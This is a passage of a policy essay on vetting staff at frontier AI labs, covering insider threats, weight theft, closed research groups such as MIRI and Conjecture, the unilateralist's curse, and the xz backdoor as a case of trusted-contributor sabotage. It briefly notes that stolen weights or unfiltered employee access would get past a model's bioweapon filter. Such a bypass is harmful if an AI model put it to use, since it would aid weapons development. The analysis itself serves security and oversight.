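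Labs can easily get this wrong now that staff have AI tools that search internal documents. AsiaOne reports that the engineer charged over the recording device at OpenAI had allegedly used one to find out which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The accountant could do the same if she had the same tool and permissions. The lab should restrict what the tool shows her before deciding that a light check is enough.

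The second employee tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon. If it can, he will see the answer, so the lab would review his contacts and log the session. Suppose he is French, flies home twice a year and has no ties to a country of concern. He passes the review, and an exemption for partner countries may cover some of the controlled technology he sees.

Suppose the tester is a Chinese citizen with no remaining ties to China. He passes the contacts review as well, but the law may still keep him out. The exemption does not cover Chinese nationals, so the lab would have to apply for a licence for him alone, submit his résumé, and keep him away from controlled work until officials decided. If the model's answer fell under the arms-export rules, official policy would be to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The lab cannot always know beforehand which rules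 an answer will fall under.

Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may therefore have to exclude such employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information. That is a large concession, because nationality then determines who may do some of the most dangerous work, even if a person's contacts are harmless. They would limit the exclusion to those tests and let the same employees use the models for other purposes.

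The third employee is an engineer who can move the raw weights. The lab would adapt the government's clearance guidelines for her, examine her finances and foreign ties, and continue vetting her throughout her employment. Under the SL5 standard she would hold level 5, with interviews, intensive monitoring and a second person to approve what she does.

Suppose an employee passes every check when she joins. Two years later she is deep in debt, and a foreign investor offers her a job. A single check at hiring would miss both. Continuous vetting might reveal the debt, and she would have a duty to report the investor. If she didn't, she would still need a colleague's approval to copy the weights.

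The OpenAI case shows why a lab would want all of these layers. According to AsiaOne, a Saudi royal in regular contact with the engineer had tried to hire him for an AI company about to launch in Saudi Arabia. A duty to report foreign contacts would cover that relationship, but only monitoring or a search of the room would find a hidden recorder.

### What labs do now

The labs' published baseline emphasises limiting access more than vetting people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which records common practice among the industry group's member companies, recommends giving staff the least access they need, requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Its list of measures against insiders does not include background checks. Putting access limits first is defensible because people cannot abuse access they don't have, but someone will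 eventually need access to the model weights.

AI labs have recently tightened their security and vetting. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and told the newspaper that it vets personnel strictly. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

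OpenAI was behind on restricting internal access. Five people familiar with its practices told the reporters of an AsiaOne article that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the five. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the main one does not contain the model weights.

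DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access after the arrest. Better vetting alone would not have fixed the repository, because vetting cannot limit what a trusted employee can see.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the new measures work, but the available assessments are unfavourable. Security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five levels, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same findings as below level 3. The difference matters because RAND expects a lab at level 3 to be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The top level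 is much further off. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the SL5 project, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of level 5, and considers it likely that AI will automate AI research before that level is reached.

Competition is one reason for the slow progress. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Gekker and colleagues argue for government help on related economic grounds. The lab pays for each extra layer of protection, but much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, so even a well-run company will spend less on security than the public would want. They also warn that very strict personnel rules can slow research and put off talented applicants, which also hurts the lab.

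### California's background-report law and the government's offer

Employment law may make it harder for labs to vet more thoroughly. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer uses an outside firm to investigate someone for a job. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

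An applicant's right to a copy of the report causes the most trouble. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A spy who read the report would learn what the investigators had found and perhaps how. But an honest applicant might learn that the investigators had confused her with someone of the same name. Common names and inconsistent spellings make such mistakes easy, and the applicant is often the only person who can spot them.

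Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the monitoring they propose for labs would be legal under California's privacy law or under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans.

The federal government has offered to help AI companies vet staff. In June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 instructed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with any AI companies that want help protecting their most advanced models. It says this help could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Khawam and Schnabel see this as a way around the Californian problem. Officials would search their own records, keep the sensitive evidence, and send the lab only a recommendation on whether to give the person access.

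This would address the main weakness of private vetting, since the government has the intelligence files and legal powers that labs lack. It would also remove a safeguard. Someone refused a clearance can normally learn the reasons and contest them, but an engineer turned down on an official's confidential advice to her employer might not be able to, unless the partnership gave her some form of review. A lab would also find it hard to ignore a negative recommendation, even one it thought mistaken, because it would be blamed if the engineer later stole something.

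Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could instead override California's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles and otherwise leave the law's protections in place. The accountant would then keep her right to see the report on her, but the engineer who can move the weights would probably lose it.

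## The case for a small closed group

Supporters of closed groups in AI think that few people understand the danger, and that the knowledge may spread before any institution has worked out whom to trust with it. They believe their position is much like that of nuclear physicists in early 1939. Chemists in Berlin had just split the uranium atom, and physicists in several countries were trying to find out whether each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. If it did, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. No government could have vetted the people who understood fission, because hardly any officials had heard of it, so the few who saw this possibility had to decide among themselves who else should learn the answer.

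### The physicists who censored themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, urged his colleagues to continue the research but keep the results from German scientists. Physicists could still send papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to establish who had discovered something first, but the editor would delay printing them. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical, but Szilard's group won his cooperation. Leading American and British physicists also agreed to the plan.

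Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused to join other physicists in an agreement to stop publishing. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, says he apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had published one letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. Publication continued freely for about another year. Philosophers now use the term "unilateralist's curse" for this problem, in which one refusal is enough to undo everyone else's silence.

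In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. He put the idea to the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, which set up the Reference Committee soon afterwards. The academy elects its own members, so established scientists in effect chose the censors. Weart (1975), in *Gregory Breit*, an interview about wartime secrecy, connects the scheme with Frank Jewett, the academy's president. An editor who was unsure about a paper on uranium sent it to Breit, who consulted a few colleagues and told the editor whether to print it, though the arrangement had no legal force.

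A paper by Louis Turner of Princeton shows why authors might need such advice. In May 1940 Turner suggested that the common form of uranium, which is useless for a bomb, could be turned into a new element that would work. That element was plutonium, which the United States used in the bomb it dropped on Nagasaki. Turner thought the idea too speculative to do any harm, but he asked Szilard whether to withhold the paper, and it stayed out of print until 1946. Turner could not have known how much the idea mattered, but Szilard could make a better guess because he knew of unpublished work elsewhere.

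The report of plutonium's discovery also came out in 1946. The journal's editor, John Tate, forwarded the withheld papers for publication that March and expected some criticism for it (APS News, 2024). Turner had waited nearly six years for public credit.

The silence's effect on Germany is harder to judge. Its most likely success came before the committee existed, when Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. But some of them realised the graphite was impure, and historians disagree about how much choosing heavy water delayed a programme that was small anyway.

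Outsiders noticed the silence. The academy announced "voluntary censorship", and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1940 Soviet physicists announced in that journal that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and no American responded. A Soviet physicist quoted by JF Ptak Science Books recalled that the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

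The committee had unusual advantages. Its field was small, most of the important American work went through a few journals, and the war soon moved most nuclear physicists into secret projects, which left few papers to screen. But keeping papers out of the journals did not stop colleagues inside the bomb project from talking. Breit, who had helped to keep those papers out, went on to supervise early work on the bomb and resigned within about a year, frustrated by slow progress and breaches of security, according to the Nuclear Museum.

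### Yudkowsky's requirements for an AI project

In 1942 the US Army took over the atomic bomb project and its secrecy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that anyone should want the same for AI. In November 2017 a researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. He replied in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* that no such project existed, and that one would need trustworthy command, closed research, strong security, a commitment to the common good, an understanding of the danger, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

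His standards for secrecy resemble those that security specialists now propose for frontier labs. Everyone on the project would have to agree with keeping the research closed, would be screened as if for a government clearance, and would learn only what their work required. The code would sit in a guarded server room with no outside connection, so that even a major government would need an exceptional effort to steal it unnoticed.

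Yudkowsky wanted this much protection because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year when the builders would have a working AGI but could not yet use it safely to prevent others from causing a catastrophe. Anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards and run it at full power. He thought leaking even the main ideas would be dangerous, because a rival who had them could build an uncontrolled version with a tenth of the labour.

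His case for closure depends heavily on this period, because a leak from a project that is a year ahead gives its rivals something they could not soon have built themselves. Closing one lab achieves much less when several reach the same point within weeks of each other.

Yudkowsky's most unusual requirement is that everybody on the project expect making an AGI safe to be extremely difficult. At least one person would also have to be able to invent new safety measures and have the authority to impose them. He thought people of ordinary caution could not recognise this ability in others, so a company where nobody had it could not hire for it. In practice, he wrote, a project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he did not entirely rule out a project led by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher.

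Few people have argued for a closed committee as openly as Yudkowsky. The self-taught programmer would not need a degree to join such a project. Her family in China would come up in the screening, but her views on AI risk might matter more than her family or her education. Only people already in the group, however, could judge whether she understands the danger. Yudkowsky may be right that this understanding is a real and rare skill, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether members were chosen for their insight or for agreeing with the founder.

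He also openly distrusted other groups. He thought military-grade security was better than his own standard, but that trying to get it would probably backfire, because a project could hardly find trustworthy command in any organisation able to provide such force. He called a single global project modelled on the Manhattan Project "unrealistic" and warned people not to try to create one. He wanted technical leaders to be able to erase the disks if their board decided to release the AI, and he wanted a board that would not object to this.

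Yudkowsky expected whoever commanded the first AGI to hold a veto over everything anyone later did with such systems. He asked for technical leaders with real moral humility, but described no procedure for removing them if they turned out to lack it.

### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI had already begun to close its own research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim an AI system at a goal, and Soares thought it very difficult to predict where that work would lead.

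He compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but no faster to compute. Probability theory helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI should publish its ideas widely if they turned out like interval arithmetic, but ideas like probability theory might help others build dangerous systems sooner, and nobody could tell in advance which kind MIRI's were.

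Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers who expected to publish avoided ideas that might be dangerous, which could include the ones they most needed. They reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. He accepted that secrecy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less outside criticism, donors would find it harder to judge the work, and staff would have fewer chances to try out possible recruits.

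MIRI's recruitment remained open in that it required no PhD or research experience. However, one way in was a workshop open only to people whom a single staff member "arbitrarily" judged to be probably good enough. A closed group can therefore give little weight to credentials and rely on someone's opinion instead.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed MIRI's secrecy policy as an experiment that would give the field data on its effects. Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and some of the staff left. He did not know whether to blame the research's failure on MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

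Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails and published work on the same problem has not solved it either. But outsiders could not examine the ideas to find the mistake or rescue the parts worth keeping, so the experiment produced much less data than Clark had hoped for. MIRI later made policy and public communication a higher priority than research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, called candour "a good default" in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

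Conjecture, a company that also works on AI safety, wrote much more detailed rules. The company grew out of EleutherAI, an open-source community that had found it awkward to handle dangerous ideas when anyone could join. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could bring AGI sooner, even the fact that the company is interested in a known technique for training networks faster. Each project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while private information may be shared with particular groups, such as another lab.

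One coordinator, the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows every secret. He settles disputes about adding people to a list and can veto a new name even when the whole team agrees. Publishing private work requires the consent of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company suggested Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as outsiders.

The policy includes a simple calculation in favour of small groups. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do so is 74 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if each person's chance is 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent if each person's chance is 90 per cent. The real figures are unknown, and the calculation assumes that one person's lapse does not make another's more likely.

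This arithmetic also supports vetting, as it does for the theft of weights. Raising each person's reliability from 95 to 99 per cent would protect the secrets about as well as cutting the group from 30 people to six, and a lab that needs hundreds of researchers cannot operate with six.

Conjecture's rules give one person a great deal of power. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, and Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is under suspicion, the next person in the line of succession decides, possibly with outside help. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, a later version, defines that line by job title instead of by name. Several researchers have left the company since 2022, many after it changed its research direction. The company cannot take back what they know, although an access list can record it.

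### Bostrom on openness and racing

MIRI and Conjecture worried that particular ideas might be dangerous. A more general argument for secrecy applies even if no single idea is dangerous. Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that publishing everything would narrow the gap between competitors. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best.

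Developers in a close race risk falling behind if they are careful. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a developer that has finished an advanced AI and needs six more months to make it controllable. It can take the six months if it has a comfortable lead, but if rivals are just behind, it may lose that lead to someone who skips the work. The same applies if the safe version is less capable. A developer far ahead might accept a system that runs a hundred times slower, at least for a while, but one in a tight race probably could not.

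Having more competitors also raises the risk that at least one will be reckless enough to go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is then 27 per cent with three competitors and 88 per cent with twenty. Larger groups find it harder to agree on a pause as well.

Bostrom doubted that many AI systems built by different people would keep each other in check, partly because openness encourages developers to copy the same designs, so the systems could share the same flaw. But he accepted that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He also favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals, and noted that talented young researchers like to work where they can publish.

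This is the strongest general case for keeping methods secret, but it has two limits. Secrecy protects whoever is ahead, so it helps only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. If the leader is reckless, publishing its methods might let a more careful rival catch up. The argument also does little to settle who should be let in. A large company with well-vetted staff could keep a lead just as well as a small circle of friends, if nobody leaked.

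### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to accept the argument about racing. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he gave it up. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not a lab announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

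Kokotajlo worries more about how few people would make the decisions. He predicts that a lab will keep its first AGI secret for months while using it to build better systems. A few dozen people would check whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and some officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to ignore. He expects the lab to tell the White House, because a president who is already involved will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Labs now let officials examine their most advanced models before release under the voluntary framework of 2026, but that is still far from the conspiracy he fears.

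He had also assumed that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to develop it first. He now believes that good people would be tempted too. They might, for instance, ask their AI how to avoid trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo wants labs to publish how capable their internal systems are and why they consider them safe, and to let employees criticise that reasoning in public without company clearance. He does not want labs to release model weights, but he would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a lab uses internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for problems. Somebody would still have to choose the researchers and protect the weights from theft, so the proposal reduces the need for vetting but does not remove it.

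One reader replied that publicity would not spread power at all, because whoever decides what goals to give the AI has the power. The reader argued that if the developers invited the public to decide, the government would take over or a badly designed vote would produce a nearly random result. This objection is serious for control over the final system, but weaker against the proposal to have more people look for faults, since a researcher can report a flaw without any share in the decision. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his new view, and is even less confident in the specific measures.

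### Researchers outside and colleagues inside

Secrecy creates a more immediate problem for safety researchers outside the labs. If they do not know how the newest systems work, they may spend years on a problem that a lab has already solved, or on a kind of model that nobody builds any more. One suggestion is for labs to share private research with selected outsiders, who would sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on publishing but would not become employees. However, academics would be reluctant to join because their careers depend on publications. Each new member would also add to the risk of a leak.

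*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* prefers a single organisation that gathers the best researchers and shares ideas openly among them but not with outsiders. Its members could then criticise each other's ideas without making those ideas public. The essay complains that MIRI could have been this organisation but fell short.

Some projects were secret even within MIRI, according to Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Taylor did research there from 2015 to 2017, before MIRI announced its policy. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

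People around her also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, on the grounds that discussing it could make it arrive sooner. After more than a year of being urged to take such dangers seriously, she came to fear that her own thoughts could do terrible harm. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which she says also involved psychedelic drugs. Critics attributed it mainly to other influences, and she answered them in *Occupational Infohazards*. Nobody can determine the cause from published accounts, so her description of the rules is more useful evidence here than the episode itself.

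It seems to conflict with Soares's report that closed rooms helped researchers think freely. Both could be right, because people inside the room can say anything to each other, while a colleague outside learns nothing and has to guess which topics are forbidden.

A defender of MIRI replied that such rules are routine in classified government work, where even members of small teams are told only what they need to know and employees are sometimes forbidden to admit that a project exists. If MIRI's secrets were worth keeping, its policy was reasonable. Another defender suggested that some researchers chose to say nothing because it was simpler than remembering what they could say. Taylor answered that the policy was compulsory and that it concealed very little. Researchers could have said that they were working on something secret without saying what it was, as Conjecture's policy later allowed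 its staff to do.

The comparison with government work is partly apt, but people with clearances usually have written rules and an official they can ask. A small nonprofit whose researchers are also each other's friends has fewer protections against a rule that someone has made up or misunderstood. MIRI was also cautious about forecasts of when AGI would arrive, which people elsewhere were publishing freely.

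How long a group stays closed may matter as much as its rules. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* argues that secrecy brings its largest gains early, while the damage to an organisation builds up slowly and unnoticed. The early successes then make it hard to stop. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have worked in secret for decades without obviously collapsing, which counts against this, although outsiders would be slow to learn of a gradual decline. The physicists of 1940 had a natural stopping point in the end of the war. Conjecture reviews its policy every quarter but sets no expiry date for its secrets.

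## Does skill go with good judgement and good intent?

Open entry seems safe if dangerous work is hard, and if the few people who can do it have a lot to lose and mostly mean well. A lab would then have little reason to ask about the programmer's brother in China. Learning to train advanced models takes years, and few people who want to do harm would get that far.

### Difficulty as a filter

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that this filter has worked so far but expects AI to break it. Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone who can release a plague today is probably a molecular biologist with a PhD, a promising career and a disciplined personality. Such people rarely want to kill strangers at great risk to themselves.

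He names some exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo obtained sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway.

Such cases would be about as rare even if skilled people were no better than others, because very few people have ever had these skills. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder with a disease if they could. Among 10,000 people with the ability, there would be about a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one such person. If AI gave the ability to 100 million people, there would be about a hundred of them. If experts are less likely than others to want to do this, spreading the ability would be even more dangerous, because the newcomers would lack the experts' reasons for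 restraint.

Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The company added a filter that detects and blocks answers that could help with such weapons, which accounts for close to 5 per cent of running costs in some models. The filter does not protect against a thief who copies the weights, or an employee who can use the model without it. A lab therefore can't assume that only its biologists could do biological harm.

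Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen raised, is that people might not use an ability just because they have it. A violent loner might lack the patience for months of laboratory work, fear infection, or want to choose his victims. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since the September 11 hijackers were patient and one attack could kill millions. He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. The objection is a good reason to lower the figure of one in a million, but in the example above that figure would have to be 10,000 times lower to offset the growth in the number of people with the ability.

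Skill is an even weaker filter against theft. Few experts would gain anything from a plague, but an engineer who steals a training method may be able to sell it or take it to a better job. Skilled engineers also know which files are worth taking. Even if skilled virologists tend to have good intent, the same may not be true of skilled people with access to trade secrets.

### The unilateralist's curse

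Good intentions would not be enough anyway, because well-meaning people make mistakes. In 1939, Joliot's refusal to stop publishing on fission was enough to end the other physicists' silence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the general problem. Several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous result, but each may misjudge its value. If the step is harmful, the person who overestimates its value most is the one who takes it.

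Suppose each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step worthwhile and going ahead with it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, this is 4.9 per cent with five people, 63 per cent with 100 and 99.3 per cent with 500, so someone in a lab of 500 people with excellent judgement would almost certainly take the harmful step.

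The chance that someone acts depends heavily on whether people's errors are independent. Colleagues read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to be wrong together. If all 500 always reached the same judgement, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the evidence is misleading 5 per cent of the time. Each person then has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging it, and nobody misjudges it the rest of the time. Each person is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but the chance that someone acts can never exceed 5 per cent, however large the group.

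Consultation also helps, but how much depends on the rule. Suppose errors are again independent and nobody may act unless one colleague agrees. This rule almost eliminates the danger in a group of five but barely reduces it in a group of 500, where an optimist can usually find another.

| People able to act | Each decides alone, independent errors | Each decides alone, partly shared errors | Needs any one colleague to agree, independent errors |
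|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.0% | 26% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5.0% | 96% |

A lab can make this much less likely by choosing the colleague in advance. If it divides the 500 people into 250 fixed pairs and both members must agree, the chance that any pair approves the harmful step is about 2.5 per cent. Labs that require two people to approve critical operations should not let staff pick their own approver. A majority vote is safer still, because five people with independent errors would approve the harmful step only about once in 100,000 times. But if the same misleading evidence has convinced most of them, they will approve it anyway.

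People who cannot consult each other can still set a higher standard for acting. In one version of the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, a person in a group of four should take a step only if they estimate its value to be above zero by a full standard deviation of the usual error. Setting a higher standard is useful when discussing the step would spread the dangerous information.

The same arithmetic applies to committees that reject too easily. If any of five members can veto an applicant, and each independently distrusts one good applicant in ten, the committee will turn away 41 per cent of the good applicants.

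None of this involves bad character, so a lab's background checks could correctly clear all 500 people and the problem would remain. The lab would do better to limit how many people can take an irreversible step alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation would be less willing to act alone. They admit that history may not support it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better methods already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would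 only slow progress further.

The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but says that people already understand the harms there and that well-meaning individuals are a minor factor. Louis Turner is a counterexample. In 1940 he thought his idea about plutonium was too speculative to matter. One reader replied to the essay with "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", a rule that would suit a lab well. Researchers could disagree freely, and only irreversible steps would need joint agreement.

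Holding a vote among the people who are able to act has a further problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the skills. A vote that leaves them out will favour the project.

### Who chooses to join

The entire staff of a frontier lab may be skewed by *selection by optimism*, in which people who think a danger is small are more likely to join the work that creates it. Suppose half of all AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other half at 18 per cent, for an average of 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of the first group would accept a job at a frontier lab, but only 20 per cent of the second, the average among those who join is 5.2 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind, but a worried employee would find that most colleagues disagree.

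Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) is an early account of who goes into AGI research. At a conference lunch, Yudkowsky discovered that the head of a corporate AGI project did not believe in evolution, and realised that "there was no test you needed to pass" before starting such a project. He thought the field attracted people who did not see how hard the problem was, while the best researchers had a realistic idea of what they could do and went into mainstream AI.

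He feared these people as a group, though he did not think they were malicious or even dangerous as individuals. He thought they could learn from each other's partial successes until they built something none of them understood. This directly challenges Polanyi, whose scientists solve the jigsaw by watching each other's progress in the same way.

Yudkowsky relied on impressions from a few conferences, and his description of the field is out of date. He expected the field to change if a breakthrough drew in stronger researchers, which has since happened. He was also writing about people who underestimated the difficulty of AGI, and someone can think AGI is easy to build and still be terrified of it.

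Researchers in industry were only slightly more optimistic about AI than academics in a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 per cent in both groups. For human-level AI, the median probability of an extremely good outcome was 12.75 per cent in industry and 10 per cent in academia, while both groups gave 5 per cent to an extremely bad one. "Industry" covers far more than the frontier labs, though, so these figures could hide a difference at the few companies that matter most here.

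*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. The group included seven current frontier-lab staff, four former staff and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those with little concern were largely academics. Lab researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject, while a PhD student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

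Selection by optimism would predict nearly the opposite. Some lab staff told the interviewers that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs, which may explain the result. People who think AI will never amount to much have little reason to fear it, but also little reason to devote a career to it. The labs attract people who expect AI to be extremely powerful, and that belief increases both their hopes and their fears. More sceptical participants thought that labs had a financial reason to exaggerate, since high expectations attract investors.

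The interviews are suggestive at best. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already worry about automated research were probably more willing to spend an hour discussing it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. In the larger survey, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave a median estimate of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the danger may make people worry, or people who already worry may think about it more.

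People who worry about AI select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience's median answer for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was between 40 and 60 per cent. The published researchers' median on a similar question was 5 per cent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap is surely due to the kind of person who attends such an event. A project that followed Yudkowsky's rule and admitted only people who expect making AGI safe to be extremely difficult would be just as unrepresentative as a lab full of optimists.

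Lab staff may still be optimistic about their own employer. A researcher can believe that AI is very dangerous and that her lab will handle it better than its rivals. People who doubt this would be more likely to refuse the job or resign. General questions about extinction cannot detect this difference in trust. A better test would be to ask people who accepted frontier-lab jobs, and people who turned them down, how much they trust the lab that made the offer.

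### The xz backdoor

Someone can do good work with bad intent, though people sometimes take good work as evidence of good intent. The best-known example is the attack on xz, a compression tool that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Several versions of Linux indirectly loaded xz's code into OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers, so anyone who controlled xz could hope to break into many machines.

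*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows the attacker from October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless settings file. Jia Tan then sent useful improvements, which Collin began to accept. In spring 2022 other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the accounts were probably fakes meant to pressure him.

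It worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found from the project's records that Jia Tan did most of its maintenance that year, including dull jobs such as handling translations. Jia Tan also arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that searches open-source programs for bugs.

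In February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like compression test samples. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that a reviewer would normally read. On an affected server, the backdoor let the attacker run any command without logging in. A few days later another programmer proposed a change to Linux that would have cut the connection between xz and OpenSSH, which may have forced the attacker to hurry. When testing tools began to report errors, Jia Tan published a false explanation and a new release with a corrected backdoor. New accounts then urged Debian, a major version of Linux, to adopt that release.

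Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins on his test system were using too much processing power. With the backdoor, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then traced the fault to xz itself. Freund (2024) published his analysis so far in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, where he told people to upgrade at once and wrote that he was not a security researcher. The bad versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux.

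After almost two and a half years of useful work, Jia Tan would have passed any test of ability. Collin had no reason to doubt the code he accepted in 2022, since those early contributions still look harmless. But he never had a verified identity for Jia Tan. A company that met its new engineer and checked a passport would have made this attack harder, though a government agency could supply a real person with real papers.

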